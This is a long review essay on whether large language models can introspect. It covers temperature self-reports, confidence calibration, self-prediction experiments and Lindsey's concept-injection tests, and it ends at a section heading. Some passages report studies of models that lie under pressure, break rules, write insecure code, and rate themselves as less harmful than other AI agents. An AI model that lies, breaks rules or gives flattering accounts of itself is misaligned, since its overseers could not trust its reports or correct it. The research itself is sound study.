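Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection, which they call lightweight. A model's self-report counts as introspective under this definition if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the self-report. They apply the definition to two conversations with versions of Google's model Gemini.

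In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. A charitable reader could match some of the other steps to real events in the network. For example, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent elephants. But Comșa and Shanahan think it far more likely that Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work, so they do not count the description as introspection.

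The other conversation was about Gemini's sampling temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a separate step then picks one at random. The temperature controls how strongly this step favours the likelier words. Changing it from 1 to T raises the ratio of any two words' probabilities to the power 1/T. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and only three times as likely at 2. The text therefore becomes less predictable as the temperature rises, and can turn into nonsense.

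When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and Gemini based its answer on the sentence, so the temperature helped cause the answer. Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection. They acknowledge that such answers are not always right, and they did not try to measure how often they are.

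Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she reads it and correctly says that she has a fever, a causal process links her state to her report, but she has not introspected. Song and colleagues propose that a process should count as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation. A model could meet this standard by reliably reporting something that an outsider would need a laborious analysis of its activations to find out.

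This definition is tied to a practical purpose. People want models to introspect because it might save them the work of investigating every model from outside. Introspection saves no work if an outsider can get the same answer with the same effort by reading the model's text.

To test Gemini-style temperature reports, Song and colleagues asked two GPT and two newer Gemini models to write sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. Whatever the real setting, all four models nearly always reported a "HIGH" temperature after a crazy sentence and a "LOW" one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, each model judged its own temperature and the other models' temperatures from the sentences they had written. No model did better than chance,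 and none judged its own temperature more accurately than other models did.

These results undermine the claim that the models were reporting their temperature, but they show less about introspection in general. Temperature acts on the network's output, so there is no reason to expect the network to contain a record of it. To detect it from within, a model would have to compare the sampled words with the probabilities it had computed for them. A model that cannot do this might still be able to report on states inside the network. Song and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger or better models could introspect.

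### An alarm that is not a monitor

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets out four criteria for a self-report that demonstrates introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: if the state were different, the description would change accordingly.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not by way of text that the model has already produced.
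- Metacognitive representation: the description derives from an internal representation of the state as the model's own, formed before or while the model gives the description.

The temperature guess does not meet the internality criterion, and neither does a model that an experimenter has steered to obsess over a subject and that notices the obsession after a few sentences. For this reason, Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more convincing than the lightweight one. He would also reserve the word "introspection" for a model's access to its current states. A model that correctly predicts how it would respond to a situation may be drawing on general facts about itself, which he prefers to call self-modelling.

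Lindsey's fourth criterion is the hardest to test because, as with the stimulated "love", a state can produce the right word directly. He therefore asks the model whether it detects any *unexpected* thought. Stimulating "love" does not by itself make "yes" the natural answer, so the model has to do more than name the state. In his experiments with states planted this way, even the best models failed more often than they succeeded.

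Singh and colleagues argue that a correct "yes" would not be enough either. To establish introspection in Armstrong's sense, they say, an experiment must use a task that requires privileged access, so that the model cannot solve it from cues in its input. The task must also require second-order computation, in which the model uses a representation about its other representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

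Privileged access alone is weak evidence of introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states (its activations). A model uses activations that represent a review's tone to classify the review as favourable or unfavourable, but nobody calls that introspection. A model can also predict its own answer to a question by computing the answer without outputting it. An outsider may be unable to make the same prediction from the question alone, but the model has only done what it would do to answer the question.

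Singh and colleagues use a simple alarm to illustrate what is missing. Suppose the alarm prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a certain list of activations passes a threshold. If altering a model's activations usually makes them larger, the alarm will usually be right, and its message will depend directly on the model's internal state. But the alarm responds only to size, and nothing in it represents the activations as having been altered. Someone who saw only its messages could not tell it apart from a mechanism that did represent them that way.

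Different kinds of self-report therefore meet different criteria:

| Self-report | Accurate? | Grounded? | Internal? | Based on a representation of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a transformer", learned in training | yes | no | no | no |
| "My temperature is high", judged from the model's own sentence | if the guess is right | yes | no | possibly, by inference |
| "I am thinking about love", while an experimenter stimulates "love" | yes | yes | yes | not necessarily |
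| "My activations were altered", from the alarm | usually | yes | yes | no |

McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to thermostats, so he might have ascribed them to the alarm too. Singh and colleagues draw on the philosopher William Ramsey, who thinks that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. For example, the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the room gets warmer. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little to this description unless the system uses the strip as a stand-in for the temperature.

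They suggest three kinds of evidence that a model has more than an alarm. First, if a feature of its activations represents "my processing is abnormal", that feature should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, the model should use the feature as information about itself, for example by hedging its answers when the feature is active. Third, researchers should be able to separate the feature from its usual trigger, larger activations, by altering activations without enlarging them and by enlarging them without making the processing abnormal. The capitals program does modestly well on the second test, since it uses the entry "I have no capital for Mongolia" to decide to ask for one.

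None of this is a direct test, as Singh and colleagues admit, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has been tampered with might be content with a good alarm. The difference matters when they want to rely on it in new circumstances, because an alarm that responds to size will miss any tampering that leaves the size unchanged, however well it has worked before.

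### Who is introspecting?

Some philosophers think there is a more basic problem, because introspection requires somebody to do it. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares a chatbot's descriptions of its thoughts to the diary of a fictional character. The diary may be full of self-examination, but the character does not exist and has examined nothing. The diary does have a real author, although a reader could not infer from it what the author was thinking. Zakharova doubts that a chatbot's descriptions have any such author.

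She argues that a person persists through time because memories, beliefs and desires carry over from moment to moment and cause later ones. A chatbot has a transcript of the conversation, which the software gives back to the network at each turn, but she thinks this is no substitute for the continuity of a mind. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she adds that different turns may run in different data centres.

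Comșa and Shanahan anticipated part of this objection. Any model could continue another's transcript as if it had been the speaker all along, so they had Gemini write its sentence and judge its temperature within a single response. Zakharova grants that a subject that existed only for a moment might conceivably introspect. She also overlooks that a model, while writing, can draw on both the earlier words and the activations it computed for them. This gives it far less continuity than a human life has, but a self-report can depend on a state from a few words ago without a lifelong subject.

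Her second objection would apply even to a momentary subject. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out, she cannot sensibly wonder whether she or someone else feels it. Many philosophers consider this immunity essential to introspection. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence lacks it. Zakharova imagines the model asking, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" The model is like a person who rereads a paragraph she wrote about elephants and infers that its author must have been anxious, an inference she could make just as well from a stranger's paragraph.

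That is a good objection to the temperature example, and Song and colleagues' second experiment supports it. But it does not apply to every possible self-report. If a model's description depended directly on its activations, rather than through any text, the model would be using information it does not have about other systems. It could still attribute the state to the wrong party, since a model also represents what the user and other characters in a conversation are thinking. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect particular internal states with the assistant character they play.

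Zakharova's third objection is that lightweight definitions count too many things as introspection. She is referring to the definitions given by Comșa and Shanahan and by Kammerer and Frankish in *What forms could introspective systems take?* (2023). For Kammerer and Frankish, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing, as when someone notices that she is tempted to overeat and leaves the kitchen. They keep the definition broad on purpose, because a richer one might build in assumptions about human minds that would be a poor guide to animals or machines, and might not even be true of humans.

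Zakharova replies with the example of a smart heating system. Its thermostats monitor each room, exchange readings, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone, but nobody would say that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova says that introspection would then differ from heating control only in what the system monitors, not in how it monitors it. If the readings happened to match somebody's mental states closely enough, that person could "introspect" by looking at a phone.

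Kammerer and Frankish do try to exclude cases like this. They say that a scientist who applies a theory to scans of her own brain is not introspecting, because with current technology the method usually could not guide her behaviour in real time. But this implies that a faster scanner would make her an introspector, which is the sort of result Zakharova complains about.

Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Two people can disagree about whether a heating system introspects and still expect the same things of it. They have a real disagreement if one of them concludes that a system can tell people things about itself that they could not easily find out otherwise. The comparison with outsiders is the right test of that claim. Some people also conclude that the system has experiences, which needs separate treatment.

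### Simulated awareness

"Simulated awareness" can refer to two different things. When Gemini claimed to have read its poem aloud, it simulated awareness roughly as a novelist does, by producing the words of someone who is aware of what they are doing. A program can also do some of what awareness does in people, by keeping track of its own states, reporting them and acting on them. The capitals program does a very small amount of this. The word "simulated" is misleading in this second case, because a program that reproduces access to its own states really has that access, just as a computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums.

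Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and deliberate action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. Lindsey thinks his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness in language models, but that they do not directly address felt experience.

Evidence that a model represents its own mental states may bear indirectly on whether it is conscious, depending on which theory of consciousness is true. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state, so such evidence would suggest that the model meets one necessary condition. The evidence might be irrelevant if consciousness depends on living tissue, as some other theories claim. Kammerer and Frankish hold that felt experience is an illusion even in people, and their definition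 of introspection allows for a machine that has the same illusion about itself.

Asking a model whether it feels pain or joy does not settle the question, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe these feelings whether or not it has them. Ethan Perez and Robert Long have proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that people can check, in the hope that the ability will carry over to questions about experience, which people cannot check. Comșa and Shanahan worry that this training might produce a "mysterious" faculty whose answers depend on internal states that nobody can identify. If such a model reported that it was suffering, its accuracy on the checkable questions would support the report only if there were reason to think that the same mechanism had produced both kinds of answer.

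## Can a language model tell what it knows?

Whether a model knows a fact is relatively easy to check, because anyone can ask the question and mark the answer. It is harder for the model itself to tell. The capitals program could check whether it had a capital for Mongolia by looking for a row in its table. A language model has no such table, and its network computes likely next words for any question, even one about a country that doesn't exist, so a fluent answer doesn't show that the model has learned the fact. To report its ignorance, the model needs some internal difference between an answer it has learned and one that merely sounds right.

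### Measuring confidence

Researchers usually ask a model how confident it is in each answer and compare that with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and gets 35 of those right, which is 70%. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right, which is 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 0.10. Real tests use more groups, often ten.

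A low calibration error is easy to get. The model in this example was right 65 times in 100, so it could have reduced the error to zero by stating 65% confidence every time, but that wouldn't have shown anyone which answers to check. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 if confidence does no better than chance. A model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly calibrated.

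### Two probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied these measures to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. In most tests they used the probabilities the model computed for possible next words, rather than asking it to name a percentage. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities were close to calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Comparing a few given answers seems easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

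"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first measures what a model knows with P(True), the probability that a particular answer is true. The model answers a question, for example "James Monroe" when asked for the third president of the United States. It is then shown the question and its answer and asked to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered uninformatively around 50%, but with twenty examples they were well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts also helped. If two of five attempts are Thomas Jefferson and only one is Monroe, Monroe looks less likely.

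The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know", and it does not need a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict the share it got right. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two thirds. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. A version trained only on trivia did much worse on a story-completion task, at 0.61, but it did respond sensibly to new information. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question.

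Kadavath and colleagues note that P(True) is a judgement about the world, since whether Monroe was the third president does not depend on the model. A model that computes it is doing roughly what the transparency theory describes, but expressing the result as a probability. P(IK) is about the model, because another model may know different things. But it measures how likely the model is to answer correctly, and a model can answer correctly without knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave them the example of a request to name a composite number (one that smaller whole numbers multiply to make) between 1 and 100. A model that picked at random would be right about three times in four, even if it didn't know which numbers were composite.

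### What recent models report

People who use a chatbot see its words, not its probabilities, and the results are much less encouraging when recent models put their confidence into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined the event forecasts of a model with 8 billion weights. Its stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50%, but its forecasts at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, are also overconfident on factual questions.

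The activations of these models often contain better information about whether an answer is right than their stated confidence does. To extract this information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. For the forecasting model, a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested, although the gain in mathematics was modest.

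A probe is a researcher's tool, however, so its success does not show that the model itself uses the information. The probe may also be detecting something other than knowledge, such as how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations from early in a model's reasoning, before it had reached an answer. Once the analysis accounted for each question's difficulty, the activations added little to predictions of which questions the model would get right. They still helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

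*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares several signals on the same questions. Models rated in advance whether they would be able to produce a name, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. These ratings had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, little or no better than chance. Other signals ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, and P(True) and a measure of how much twenty attempts at an answer varied were among the best. The number of times a model claimed to have a name on the tip of its tongue ranged from 4 to 1,468 across models, while the number of names it failed to produce but could recognise ranged only from 132 to 521. How often a model makes this claim evidently depends more on how it learned to speak than on what it has in memory.

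Even if stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a model is right, it may be a fairly good indication of how committed the model is to its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later had to submit the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When Kumaran altered the activations of Google's Gemma models along the direction associated with stated confidence, this changed how often they abstained. People take "90% sure" to mean that the answer is very likely to be true. If a model decides whether to abstain based on its commitment to the answer, it will withhold some right answers and submit many wrong ones.

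Much of this research uses small models with public weights, because a probe needs access to activations. The leading commercial models may do better. The usual remedy is to train a model so that its stated confidence matches the more accurate signal. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for instance, takes texts written by a reasoning model, replaces the confidence stated in them with a probe's estimate, and trains another model of the same family on the edited texts.

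### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that leads a model to answer a question or decline it. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues identified patterns of activation in Gemma models that depend on whether the model can recall facts about a named person or thing. Some patterns are active for well-known basketball players, films, songs and cities, and others for obscure ones. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern could make the chat model refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent facts about people it would otherwise have said it did not know.

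Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The activity that leads to "I can't answer that" is on by default whenever a user asks a question, and a familiar name turns it off. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, because nothing has turned the default off. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name activity, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

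The same failure can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not retrieve one of his titles, so it produced a plausible one. This is like the capitals program checking only that it had a row for Mongolia, and not whether the second column was empty. Similarly, Singh and colleagues cite psychological research showing that what feels to people like insight into their own memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity.

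A pattern for familiar names functions partly as a second-order representation, since it affects whether the model attempts an answer. But it need not represent anything about that particular model. Every model's training data covers famous people, so a pattern representing "this person is famous" would work almost as well as one representing "I know about this person".

### Its own knowledge, or easy questions?

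Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might estimate how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using only the trivia questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each model's estimate therefore contained a little information about that model in particular.

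Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained one probe on a model's own activations as it read a question, and another on a different model's activations for the same question. Both probes had to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across all the questions, the first probe had no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detected whether the second model knew the answer would usually be right about the first model too.

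When Ashuach and colleagues counted only the questions on which the two models differed, the probe on the model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense because a model's ability to recall a fact depends on what training left in its weights, whereas much of what makes a mathematical problem hard is visible in the problem. The result may also explain why *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which did not exclude questions on which models agree, found that models were no better at predicting their own correctness than other models were.

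So a model's activations contain some private information about which facts it knows. To have self-knowledge, the model would have to use this information in its reports, and the feeling-of-knowing ratings suggest that it uses very little of it.

### Predicting one's own answers

Privileged access should be easier to see when a question is about the model's own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the next word they would write. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers also asked models whether their answer to a prompt would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without first writing out any reasoning.

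Without extra training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same examples to see whether it could predict the first model equally well. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Even with more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o did not predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

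Two further results are hard to explain as memorised facts. In the first, the trained models' self-predictions moved towards their full range of answers, although training included only each model's most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated prediction of the second letter gives "a" a probability of 70%. In one test, Llama's average error in predicting itself fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved on the untrained figure. In the second, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, with no questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

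Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. The network would work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. Self-simulation would explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable, since a network cannot compute a whole story while producing a single word. It would also make the result less impressive because, as Singh and colleagues object, a model can simulate itself without representing any of its own states. The ability has little practical use so far, since anyone who wants to know how a model would continue a sentence can just ask it to continue the sentence.

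The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict something people might want to know, whether Llama would abandon its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### Describing habits

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe habits that nobody had described to them. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, and then asked the models about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked for its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. Models trained to write insecure software described their code as insecure. In a third experiment, the model learned to play a game in which it had to get a person to say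 a secret word without using the word itself, and it could afterwards give hints about the word.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three experiments and found that very little has to change inside a model. They could replace the training with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's activations for every prompt. With the best vectors, the model described its habit correctly in all its answers about risk, 87% of those about insecure code and more than 60% of those about the secret word. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other seldom worked, so there was no sign that the model had a general ability to notice its own habits.

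This suggests that training may add something like a constant push towards "risky", which could affect both which lottery the model picks and which word it uses for itself. The self-description would be grounded, since removing the push would change it, but the model would not need to represent the habit as its own, just as it would not need to in Lindsey's example of the stimulated "love". Another explanation involves only the training text. People who discuss insecure code on the internet tend to call it insecure, and a model trained to write it may repeat that association.

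An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain by association. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using a randomly generated weight for each feature of the options. The model could then state these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices, and it could not have learned them from text on the internet. Singh and colleagues accept that the controls are strong but note that the model may have stored facts about itself during training, rather than observing its decisions as it makes them. A model's self-reports can at least follow later changes in its behaviour. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), researchers found that models with harmful behaviour from training rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings shifted back when further training corrected the behaviour.

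All these habits were strong, simple and recently trained. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models can describe the behaviour they already have. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things such as give in to pushback, lie under pressure or break a rule, and asked the models to predict how these rates would vary from one situation to another. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

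That improvement did not come from self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, and averaging *other* models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. The only consistent effect of putting "you" in the question was to make the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

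Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that also fits the earlier findings. A model can compute the word it would write next in a single pass through its network, but how often it gives in to pushback is a pattern across thousands of conversations, which no single pass contains. They also tried training models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so a model could end up accurately describing how it behaved before the training.

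In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour, even when it is trained only on explanations of its old behaviour. They trained a small model to answer questions such as how its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. They took the correct answers from the model's behaviour before training and used a second training signal to keep its behaviour close to the original, but it still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour led to different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

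Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. This changed the model's explanation at largely the same places in the network where it changed the answer, with a correlation of 0.89. That is good evidence of grounding for a narrow kind of question. Without the signal that limited the drift, the correlation was only 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The researchers do not claim that the model is aware of its computations.

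### Knowledge of grammar

If Llama predicts Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o does, the reason may be that the two models have different training and tendencies, so Llama's guesses naturally lean the way its behaviour does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) set out to remove this weakness in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The same doubt applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by a model from another family. A fair test needs an outside model that is very similar to the model being tested.

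Grammar is a convenient subject for testing introspection because researchers can measure a model's judgment of a sentence in two ways. They can compute the probabilities the model gives to "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities shows which sentence the model treats as more likely and by how much. They can also ask the model which is the better English sentence. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its answers should track its own probabilities better than they track those of a very similar model.

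Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. Some were closely related, including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. All the models picked the grammatical sentence more often than chance, whether judged by the probabilities they assigned or by their answers when asked, so they could do the task. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Its answers matched the probabilities of nearly identical models about as well. Once the researchers allowed for how similar each pair of models was, a model's own probabilities predicted its answers no better than another model's did.

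They got the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of these texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which have no right answer that a model could have learned elsewhere. That should have made introspection easier to detect.

The models seem to have two kinds of knowledge about language, one for writing and another for answering questions about writing. A person can have one without much of the other, like a child who speaks perfect English or a foreigner who has memorised a grammar book. The finding does not directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict their own behaviour, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. But it does mean that if a model predicts its own behaviour better than an unrelated model can, this is weaker evidence of privileged access than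 it looks.

### Labels from a model's own activations

Other researchers have designed tasks meant to require a model to use information about its internal state. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models short sentences about things people had done, some of them morally wrong, such as telling a crying baby that one hated her. Each sentence had one of two labels based on the model's own activations, and the model had to work out from the examples how to label a new sentence. In one version, the label came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing. In another, it depended on where the activations fell along the direction in which they varied most. The models did well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that they could monitor their activations.

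Singh and colleagues asked whether a model could get the labels right just by reading the sentences. If the probe detects wrongdoing, a model can match it by sorting the sentences by wrongdoing, without using any activations. So they shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe, which then picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations. This direction had nothing to do with ethics but still gave every sentence a definite label. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. For the other version, the researchers trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the words of a sentence before the network processes them in context. These classifiers did as well as the models or better.

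Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. For example, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The study used the model's activations to compute how strongly each answer was represented across the network's layers, and sorted the results into three groups. The model then had to predict which group its result fell into. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anything in the prompt was false.

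| Whose strength the labels describe | Model | Accuracy of the model | Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned answer (Paris) | Llama 3-70B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The learned answer (Paris) | Gemma 3-27B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The contradicting answer (Rome) | Llama 3-70B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The contradicting answer (Rome) | Gemma 3-27B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

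Some of the differences are small, but the classifier only has to match the model. If two names are enough to do as well as the model, then doing that well doesn't require access to the model's internal conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect how common a name is, since models tend to recall facts about frequently mentioned things more reliably.

This means that success on these tasks does not establish privileged access. The models may still have such access, and may even have used it to solve the tasks, because introspection and reading the input would produce the same labels. The experiment with shuffled labels comes closer to showing that models lack access, but the test is arguably too strict. People can report being hungry but not the combined activity of an arbitrary set of neurons, and a model might likewise have access only to states that play some part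 in its processing. Access to those states is hard to test, because their labels can usually be inferred from the text.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the model's state directly by adding a pattern for the contradicting answer to its activations. The model's predictions shifted as they should if it was monitoring its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the predictions would also have shifted if the model had worked them out from the two names, because the added pattern would have affected that calculation. Lindsey ran a better experiment, leaving the text alone, planting a state that the text gave no hint of, and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

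## Can a language model detect a state planted inside it?

To plant a state in a model, an experimenter needs a pattern of activations whose meaning they already know. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made such patterns for 50 words, including "bread", "secrecy" and "volcanoes". He prompted Claude with "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted the average of those recordings from the one for bread. The difference is a list of numbers that represents whatever sets bread apart from other topics. He also made patterns from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, he subtracted the activations for an ordinary text from those for a text in capital letters to get a pattern for "all caps".

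The next step is to add the pattern to the model's activations while it processes a different text. If h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and v is the pattern, the model continues its computation with

h + αv

in place of h. The number α sets the strength. Lindsey calls this technique concept injection. A strong enough dose of the bread pattern makes a model bring up bread whatever the subject, which is some evidence that the pattern means what the experimenter thinks it means.

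Lindsey told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before the question and lasted until the end of the answer. The prompt was the same in every trial, so the model could not tell from the text whether he had injected a thought.

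An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported a thought before naming the right concept. The required order excludes cases where a model first outputs "bread" and then infers from that word that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought.

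The failures varied with the injection's strength and layer. Models usually missed weak injections and were overwhelmed by strong ones. With a strong "vegetables" pattern, Opus 4.1 wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes a model denied the injection in an answer that the pattern had affected, such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". After an injection in a late layer, the model once denied noticing anything, described its mental state as its typical "amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself. Models did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

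Even a successful answer may be partly made up. When Opus 4.1 detected the "all caps" pattern, it correctly related the pattern to loudness or shouting, but it also called the thought "overly intense", which the experiment could not check. The model also needed the explanation at the start. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

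### Three further experiments

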